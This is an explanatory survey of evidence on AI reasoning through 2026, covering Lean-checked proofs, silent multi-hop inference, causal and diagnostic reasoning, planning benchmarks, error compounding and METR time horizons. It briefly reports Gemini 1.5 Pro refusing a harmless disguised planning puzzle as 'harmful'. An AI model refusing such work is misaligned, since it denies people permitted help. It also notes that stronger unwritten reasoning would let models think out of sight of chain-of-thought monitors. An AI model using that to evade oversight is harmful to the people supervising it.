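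Chance alone would produce some of that variation. A model with a 90% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly has a standard deviation of 3 points, since √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so its scores on 50 versions would range from roughly 83% to 97% even if it understood every version equally well. Chance doesn't explain why average scores fell, or the results of the other half of the experiment, in which the team added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Such additions lowered scores by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost 17.5%.

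School word problems are no longer a serious obstacle. djbinder notes that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025. The contest uses new problems every year, so memorised templates are unlikely to explain those results. The kiwi example is still a reason for concern about robustness, but the claim that models can't do multi-step inference was about GPT-4 and its contemporaries and is now out of date.

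### The mathematics of 2026

By autumn 2026, AI was proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Quanta Magazine reported that in September a group of 10,000 OpenAI agents showed that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction.

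Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the places where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a known bound on how many zeros obey it, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

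In early December, djbinder wrote that AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. The results would be less impressive if they were mostly counterexamples, because a lucky search can find a single object that breaks a rule.

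The October release is also the best evidence on how often the models succeed. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of the total. By the company's own count, it had fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Anyone who sees only the successes will overestimate the model's chances of solving the next problem, though mathematicians fail at most open problems too.

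### What a proof checked in Lean shows

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A theorem's statement and its proof are separate pieces of code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes such a proof as checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

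Lean's kernel can't check whether the code states the theorem the author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't exclude it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. More commonly, the code proves something true but weaker than the paper's main result. Of the 290 results in the October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" might assume it did.

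For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) rules out this kind of mistake. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and dozens of people compiled all 17 million lines. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also checks that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, since an author could otherwise add the conclusion as an assumption.

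The checker might have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Breitner had built a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. This checker accepted the Riemann proof, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

For this theorem, it is about as certain as anything in mathematics that the answer is right and every step is valid. The proof is also a striking exception to the prediction that long chains of inference break down. The Lean proof checker is part of the explanation, because it immediately flags any step that fails. Without that help, models still make mistakes. Three papers from the October release were withdrawn over a sign error, none of which had Lean code.

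The certificate doesn't show how Claude and Alpöge found the proof or what each contributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician working with a model. The October results, most of which took around three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation by Leech and colleagues' account, are better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance.

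### Is it search plus recall?

A sceptic can accept all of these proofs and still deny that the models reason. On this view, training on nearly all published mathematics gives a model every known technique, and the model has enough computing power to try combinations until one works. A checker like Lean then rejects the failures.

There is good evidence that some of AI's apparent reasoning is recall. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of math problems. AI's early successes with them were mostly literature search, according to Scientific American, although in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. One website moved 111 Erdős problems from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of them had been solved years earlier, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported. A model might therefore remember the answer to a problem that is still listed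 as open.

Recall can't explain a proof that nobody had written, but it can supply the methods used in one, and mathematicians have recognised some of their own in AI solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with a certain object from the study of random and repeating processes. He found it in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. Seeing that a tool from one field fits a distant problem is ordinarily called analogy, so his example supports the case for inference more than the case against it.

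Search has a similar limit. If a proof needs 50 steps and each step has 20 plausible options, there are 20⁵⁰ paths, or about 10⁶⁵, and 10,000 agents could never try a noticeable fraction of them. A successful search must choose well among the options, which is the part of mathematics that people used to call insight. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, which also makes blind search implausible.

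The sceptic has a better case about whether AI can form new concepts. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao's prediction in March that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between separate fields. Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains either, because it is too long and too rough to read easily. An earlier OpenAI result excluded zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on this result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds more like expert recombination than a new theory.

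AI can carry out long deductions, and whether it can invent new mathematics depends on how new an idea has to be. This doesn't establish that the skill carries over to reasoning outside mathematics. Williams thinks models may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics is unusual because its premises are explicit and a program can check the conclusion.

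### Inference without written steps

When a model must answer at once, without writing out intermediate steps, it has only the fixed number of layers that compute the next token. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", it has to identify John Lennon in the early layers so that enough layers remain to retrieve Yoko Ono.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented facts in *The Two-Hop Curse*. They trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of facts in separate documents, one linking A to B and the other linking B to C, and asked for the link from A to C. The model could answer when it was allowed to write out the steps, but did no better than chance without them. If both facts appeared together, in training or in the prompt, it could combine them without writing out the steps. As with the reversal curse, the model had trouble using facts it had stored, and putting those facts into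 its context largely solved the problem.

Newer models do better with facts they know well. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked several models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon), and didn't let them write anything before answering. In his results, published at the start of 2026, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while GPT-4 got about 10% and 4%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

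In December 2025 Greenblatt also measured silent inference on maths problems. He estimated the time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered immediately, it had a 50% success rate on problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes, and this horizon had been doubling every nine months. The 3.5-minute figure is rough because the human times are the model's own estimates for a typical AIME contestant, but the upward trend is less sensitive to errors in those estimates.

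A weakness in inference without written steps may not be built into the architecture. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained the tiny GPT-2 Small to multiply with written steps, then removed the steps a few at a time. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. The limitation matters little for completing tasks, because a model can usually write out its steps. It matters more to people who supervise AI by reading its chain of thought, and an improvement would be partly bad for them because the model could do more reasoning that they can't see.

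### Causes in messy data

In 1986 Charig and colleagues compared treatments for kidney stones in the *British Medical Journal*. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive operation in 83% of another 350. The newer operation looks better until the patients are divided by the size of their stones:

| | Open surgery | Less invasive operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
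| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
| All patients | 78% | 83% |

Open surgery did better in both groups. It had the lower total because doctors used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. To estimate what would happen if everyone had the same operation, an analyst can weight each group by its share of all 700 patients, 51% with small stones and 49% with large ones:

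Open surgery: 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% ≈ 83%

Less invasive operation: 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69% ≈ 78%

Any current model can easily do the arithmetic, but it is harder to recognize that the calculation should include stone size because size influenced both the choice of operation and the outcome. If the extra variable had been something the operation caused, such as blood loss, adjusting for it could have hidden part of the real effect. The analyst has to know how the data came about to distinguish these cases, since a table of numbers looks the same in both.

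Much of the research on language models avoids this difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) told models which variables were correlated and asked whether a given causal claim followed. The 17 models they tested did little better than chance, and models they trained on the task did much worse when the team renamed the variables or reworded the question. But each question has a provably correct answer, so the task tests deduction about causes, and models have since improved most at deduction.

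In their 2026 survey, Anand and colleagues still listed weak causal grounding and trouble telling correlation from causation among the recurring failures. But surveys draw on older studies, so these findings may not apply to the newest models. For causal inference, there is no evidence comparable to that from mathematics, either for or against AI's ability. No proof-checking kernel can certify that an analyst has considered every common cause. It is plausible that AI is still poor at causal inference from messy data in late 2026, but nobody has shown this for the strongest models.

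### Finding the best explanation

Doctors use abduction whenever they diagnose. Suppose illness A is 50 times as common as illness B, but a patient has a symptom that occurs in 1% of A cases and 80% of B cases. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by how much better one illness predicts it:

odds of A against B = 50 × (0.01 / 0.80) = 0.625

Illness B is now the more likely of the two, at about 62%. But the calculation compares only the illnesses on the list, and no formula supplies the idea that the patient might have illness C instead. If the patient does have C, both the 62% and the diagnosis are wrong.

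AI seems to be better at abduction than its reputation suggests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step consultations. The system saw a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. OpenAI's o3, in a harness that made it play a panel of doctors, diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, while experienced doctors averaged 20%. The comparison favors the AI because the doctors weren't allowed to use search engines or ask colleagues, as they normally would with cases this strange. But a system that could only match familiar patterns shouldn't get 80% on cases that a journal selected for being puzzling.

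Each of those cases had a definite answer, and everyone involved knew there was something to explain. Outside a test, a reasoner often has to notice for itself that something needs explaining. Song and colleagues report that language models tend to favour information that fits what they have already assumed, and that they are influenced too much by what they read first. Much of that research used older models, but the small model that took Washington to mean the state behaved the same way in 2026.

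## Planning and carrying out long tasks

Once the traveller's agent has worked out what the cancelled flight affects, it has to choose what to do and in what order. AI researchers were writing programs for this kind of problem, called planning, half a century before ChatGPT, so it has an exact definition and a computer can check whether a plan works. Between 2022 and 2024, several influential papers concluded that language models couldn't plan.

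### States, actions and goals

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard definition, in which a planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one in which every fact in the goal is true, and each action's preconditions must be true when its turn comes.

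The usual test case is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. It can lift a block only if the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C, A is clear | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty |
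| 2. Put down C | Hand holds C | C is on the table, C is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C |
| 3. Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B | B is on the table, B is clear, hand is empty |
| 4. Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C, B is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B, C is clear |
| 5. Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A | A is on the table, A is clear, hand is empty |
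| 6. Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, A is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A, B is clear |

Achieving the goal facts one at a time doesn't work here. If the robot puts B on C first, A is stuck under both of them. If it clears A and puts it on B first, it has to take A off again before it can lift B. Textbooks call this the Sussman anomaly. A planner could solve it by trying everything, because three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements. But five blocks can stand in 501 and ten in about 59 million, so trying everything soon becomes impractical.

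### Making a plan and following it

Making a plan is only part of the job. The traveller's agent should also check that the plan works, execute it, and revise it if the new hotel turns out to be full. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another, so PlanBench has separate tests for them. These are the scores of two early models on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks:

| Test | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
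|---|---|---|
| Make a plan that reaches the goal | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Check a given plan and explain any fault | 58.6% | 12.0% |
| Predict the state after a given list of actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |

In the prediction test, the model gets a starting state and a list of valid actions, so it doesn't choose any actions and only has to update the facts, as in the table of six actions above. GPT-4 failed about two thirds of the time, so much of its trouble with planning may have come from losing track of where the blocks were.

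People usually plan long tasks by breaking the goal into sub-goals and planning each one separately, which is called hierarchical planning. The traveller would choose the order of the cities before looking at flights, and the flights before planning how to get to the airport. This greatly reduces the search, because ten options at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ possible sequences, while four sub-goals of five steps each have only 4 × 10⁵ in total. The reduction depends on the sub-goals not interfering with each other, unlike those in the Sussman anomaly, and on each one being achievable. For example, an agent that fixes the order of the cities may find out later that two of them have no connecting flight.

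The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle that hierarchical planning solves completely. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack to another peg. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each of the two smaller stacks is the same problem with one disk fewer. If T(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then

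T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1

Since T(1) = 1, this gives 3 moves for two disks, 7 for three and 2ⁿ − 1 for n disks. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. The plan fits in three lines of text for any number of disks, but each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed to carry it out.

### Blocks in disguise

Language models are trained on a lot of text about stacking blocks, so a correct plan might come from familiar phrases. To test this, the PlanBench team made versions of the problems with different names. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes one version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which the robot's actions have names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". The rules are the same, so the new names don't affect a conventional planning program.

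Language models did much worse on the disguised problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report that the best of ten models, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones. No model reached 5% on the disguised version, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt it because answering would be harmful. Even when the researchers told GPT-4 which disguised word stood for which ordinary one, it got only 10% right. This is good evidence that models of that generation relied more on familiar wording than on the rules.

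The same paper reports the first scores for a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 problems with no solution, it identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote a complete plan for 54. Running it cost about $42 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 standard problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

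### Language models overtake a planning program

The PlanBench problems are small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems from eight areas of an international planning competition in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks so that no model could have seen them in training, gave the models no tools, and had a program check every plan. They compared the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won one of the competition's tracks in 2023, and gave it 30 minutes per task.

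| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that the solved tasks include Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Models such as GPT-5 can therefore plan, although "language models can't plan" was a fair summary of the evidence in early 2024. The improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably comes from training for reasoning, as Corrêa and colleagues suggest.

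Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planner comes with caveats. It was ahead in four of the eight areas, two of which involve very repetitive plans, and well behind in others, such as planetary rovers, where it solved 16 tasks and the planner solved 31. The planner also ran on a single processor core and needed only seconds for many tasks, while the language models used far more computing power. Any valid plan counted, however long, and conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

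When the tasks used random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld or another well-known puzzle from the structure of the rules. It did this in four of the eight areas and never in the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because the random names led it to solve seven fewer tasks in each group of four areas.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of PlanBench's Mystery Blocksworld problems without help, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. When GPT-5.4 just had to translate the problems for a conventional planner, the success rate was 100%. The gap between the two models probably doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 lacks an ability Gemini 3 Flash has. Across four PlanBench tests, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, which suggests that GPT-5.4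 ran with settings that gave it little room to reason.

Reviews still list planning among the missing abilities. In August 2026, Akinrele and colleagues described current systems as reactive, dependent on outside instructions, and unable to keep to a goal across many interactions. These problems differ from the one PlanBench measures. A planning test gives the goal and every rule in advance, whereas a player in an unfamiliar game first has to discover them. A model can therefore solve hundreds of competition tasks and still lose track of what a traveller wants from a trip.

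### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 a team at Apple published the best-known argument that reasoning models have a hard limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld, and two others:

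- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping forward.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Models had to write out the full list of moves, and one illegal move counted as failure. Accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost nothing. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop came at around eight disks. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The models wrote longer chains of thought as puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even with plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that there may be a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

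Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with Claude Opus. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. He also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much text a model could produce. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models got 15 disks right, although he ran few trials.

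The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Apple's revised paper leaves out the impossible cases. But the models were already failing at three pairs, a solvable case. The objection about length is weaker. Apple also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks, and the models collapsed at eight, far below the limit, as Lawsen concedes. With ten disks, the first illegal move typically came about 100 moves into a 1,023-move solution. Lawsen's short programs show that the models had the right method available, but not that they could have invented it, since code for this puzzle is common online.

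Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still broke down at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and sometimes got stuck moving disks back and forth. The size of a puzzle is a poor guide to how hard it is to plan. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini managed 100 pairs with a boat for four but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work.

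Apple's most striking result, that supplying the algorithm didn't help, is less informative than it looks. For Checker Jumping, the supplied algorithm was to try every legal move and back up when stuck, so the model still had to do the whole search. For the Tower of Hanoi, the models probably knew the method already, but they still couldn't follow it for a few hundred moves. *LEAD* (2026) is better designed to find out why. It gives the model the best strategy for either puzzle and has it write down every move and the resulting position, so a tester can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the pieces.

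Apple's finding about execution still stands. Reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long procedures that they could describe correctly, and they reasoned less on the hardest problems. But the claim of a fundamental barrier has not held up. Within a year, newer models were writing valid plans of several hundred steps for problems that, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, have no standard solution procedure.

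### How errors compound

By the formula that Dziri and colleagues used for long calculations, a run of H steps succeeds with probability pᴴ, as long as every step has the same chance p and nobody repairs mistakes. To find how long a run can be before its chance of success falls to s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance (s = 0.5) of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a rise from 99% to 99.9% on short questions makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though it looks like progress is running out on benchmarks. If the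 required chance of success is 80% instead of 50%, the feasible length at 99% accuracy falls from 69 steps to 22.

The formula doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, a constant error rate per move would give it about a 66% chance of solving the puzzle with eight disks, but its actual accuracy was close to zero. Its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzle.

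Sinha and colleagues looked for a cause with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model got a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

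The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team edited the conversation so that some of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the conversation contained, the more often the model made new ones at turn 100. Language models learn to continue text in the same pattern, so earlier mistakes apparently make another mistake more likely. Models with over 200 billion parameters had the same problem. When the team let Qwen3 models reason before each answer, the effect disappeared, even when every previous answer was wrong.

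Written reasoning also allowed much longer runs. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could add up at most a handful of numbers in a single answer and still be right 80% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. But adding numbers is much simpler than anything the traveller needs, and these sums don't have to be done in order, so we can't infer much from this result about 2,000 steps of real work.

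The other assumption, that nobody repairs mistakes, is often false for agents, because an agent that sees an error message can try something else. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten mistakes. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, so it can take 693 steps instead of 69 before its chance of avoiding such damage falls to about 50%. This works only for mistakes the agent can undo, which excludes buying the wrong non-refundable ticket.

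### How METR measures a time horizon

Counting steps is hard outside puzzles, because nobody can say how many steps it takes to fix a bug. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI for dangerous capabilities, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take about a second, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

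METR then had professionals with about five years' experience on average do most of the tasks. The length t of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, and for 21 tasks METR's researchers estimated it. Each AI agent tried every task about eight times, with each attempt scored as a success or a failure. The last stage is to fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (ln h − ln t)

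The fit gives two numbers for each agent, h and β. When a task's length t equals h, x is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported in March 2026 that the 50% horizon was about 55 minutes and the 80% horizon about 20 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Those figures make β about 1.37, so the curve predicts a success rate of 96% on five-minute tasks and 12% on four-hour tasks.

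Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. METR has measured stronger models since, most recently in November 2026. Unlike the formula for compounding errors, the horizon accounts for errors the agent corrects along the way. If the error rate were constant and errors were never corrected, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. METR's paper reports a ratio between four and six, but the later figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give less than three, so we can't tell from these ratios how agents' errors add up.

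METR's researchers also read through failed attempts and attributed to poor planning or poor choice of tools only 4 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 6 of 32 by o1. GPT-4's most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed (12 cases, against 2 for o1), while o1's was giving up too early (16 cases). The samples are small and the two models failed at different tasks, but the results suggest that by late 2024 bad plans weren't the main obstacle to finishing long tasks.

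### What the number does not mean

An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a human expert two hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses that the horizon refers to the human's time, and the agent may finish the same task in minutes or run for much longer. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long the agent can work unsupervised. The agent may also be unable to do some tasks that take a person much less than two hours.

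The figure also depends on whose work is timed. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make some repairs to METR's own software. The agents' results matched the contractors' times. A job that takes a newcomer 110 minutes might take a maintainer between 6 and 22, so an employer comparing an agent with experienced staff should use the maintainers' times.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from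 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Measurements become unreliable at the top of the scale, and researchers usually leave models with horizons above 16 hours out of the trend.

METR's choice of tasks matters most for a traveller who wants an agent to arrange a trip. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a program could score every METR task automatically, and that training with automatic rewards works best on such tasks. METR also rated its longer tasks for "messiness", such as a situation that changes while the agent is working or a resource that can run out. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Scores on messy and tidy tasks were improving at similar rates, so METR found no sign that progress on messy work had stalled. But a trip in which hotels fill up and the customer changes her mind is messier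 than most of what METR tested, so the length of the software tasks an agent can complete is probably too optimistic a guide to how it would handle the trip.

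## Learning how an unfamiliar situation works

Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi come with explicit rules and goals, but the traveller's agent will often have to work without them. Suppose she can only reach her next city by ferry, and the ferry company's website has one button that checks the price and another that buys the ticket, neither labelled in a language the agent knows. The agent has to explore, by trying things and watching what happens, and infer both the site's rules and what a finished booking looks like. If this goes well, the agent forms the world model it needs for planning, which is an internal description of how the situation works that lets it predict what its actions will do.

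An agent can learn all this and lose it as soon as the task ends. A language model keeps what it has worked out about the ferry site in its context or in notes, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns unfamiliar games this way. It tests guesses about the rules with short batches of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Its weights are not trained on the test games, so without those files it would have to work out each game again. A model could therefore be excellent at learning new situations and still deserve the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for long-term memory storage.

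### Intelligence as efficient learning

The best-known tests of this ability come from François Chollet, an AI researcher who thinks most benchmarks measure the wrong thing. A developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any single task by giving it enough practice data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may reflect only that preparation. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. If one person masters the ferry site in five clicks and another needs fifty, they end up equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently, unless she had already used a similar site.

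Each puzzle in Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly until OpenAI's first reasoning models arrived in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on it, according to the *Results* scoreboard of ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet helped start.

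Practice probably explains some of that progress. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, used the colours that ARC puzzles assign to numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The model must have seen many such puzzles in training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

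### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The standard prompt tells a model to win but doesn't explain what winning involves. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols and rely only on ideas people pick up very early, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To limit how much models can practise for the test, ARC Prize keeps 110 games private and designed them to be unlike the 25 public ones.

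The foundation divides the ability into four components: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In the game cd82, for example, a player explores by pressing keys and discovers that one turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player then has to model how the bucket's position determines where the paint goes, recognise that a small picture in the corner is the goal, and plan the turns and dips that reproduce it. The final score combines all four components, so a low score doesn't show which of them failed.

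To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, as it describes in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Around ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for each completed level as

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

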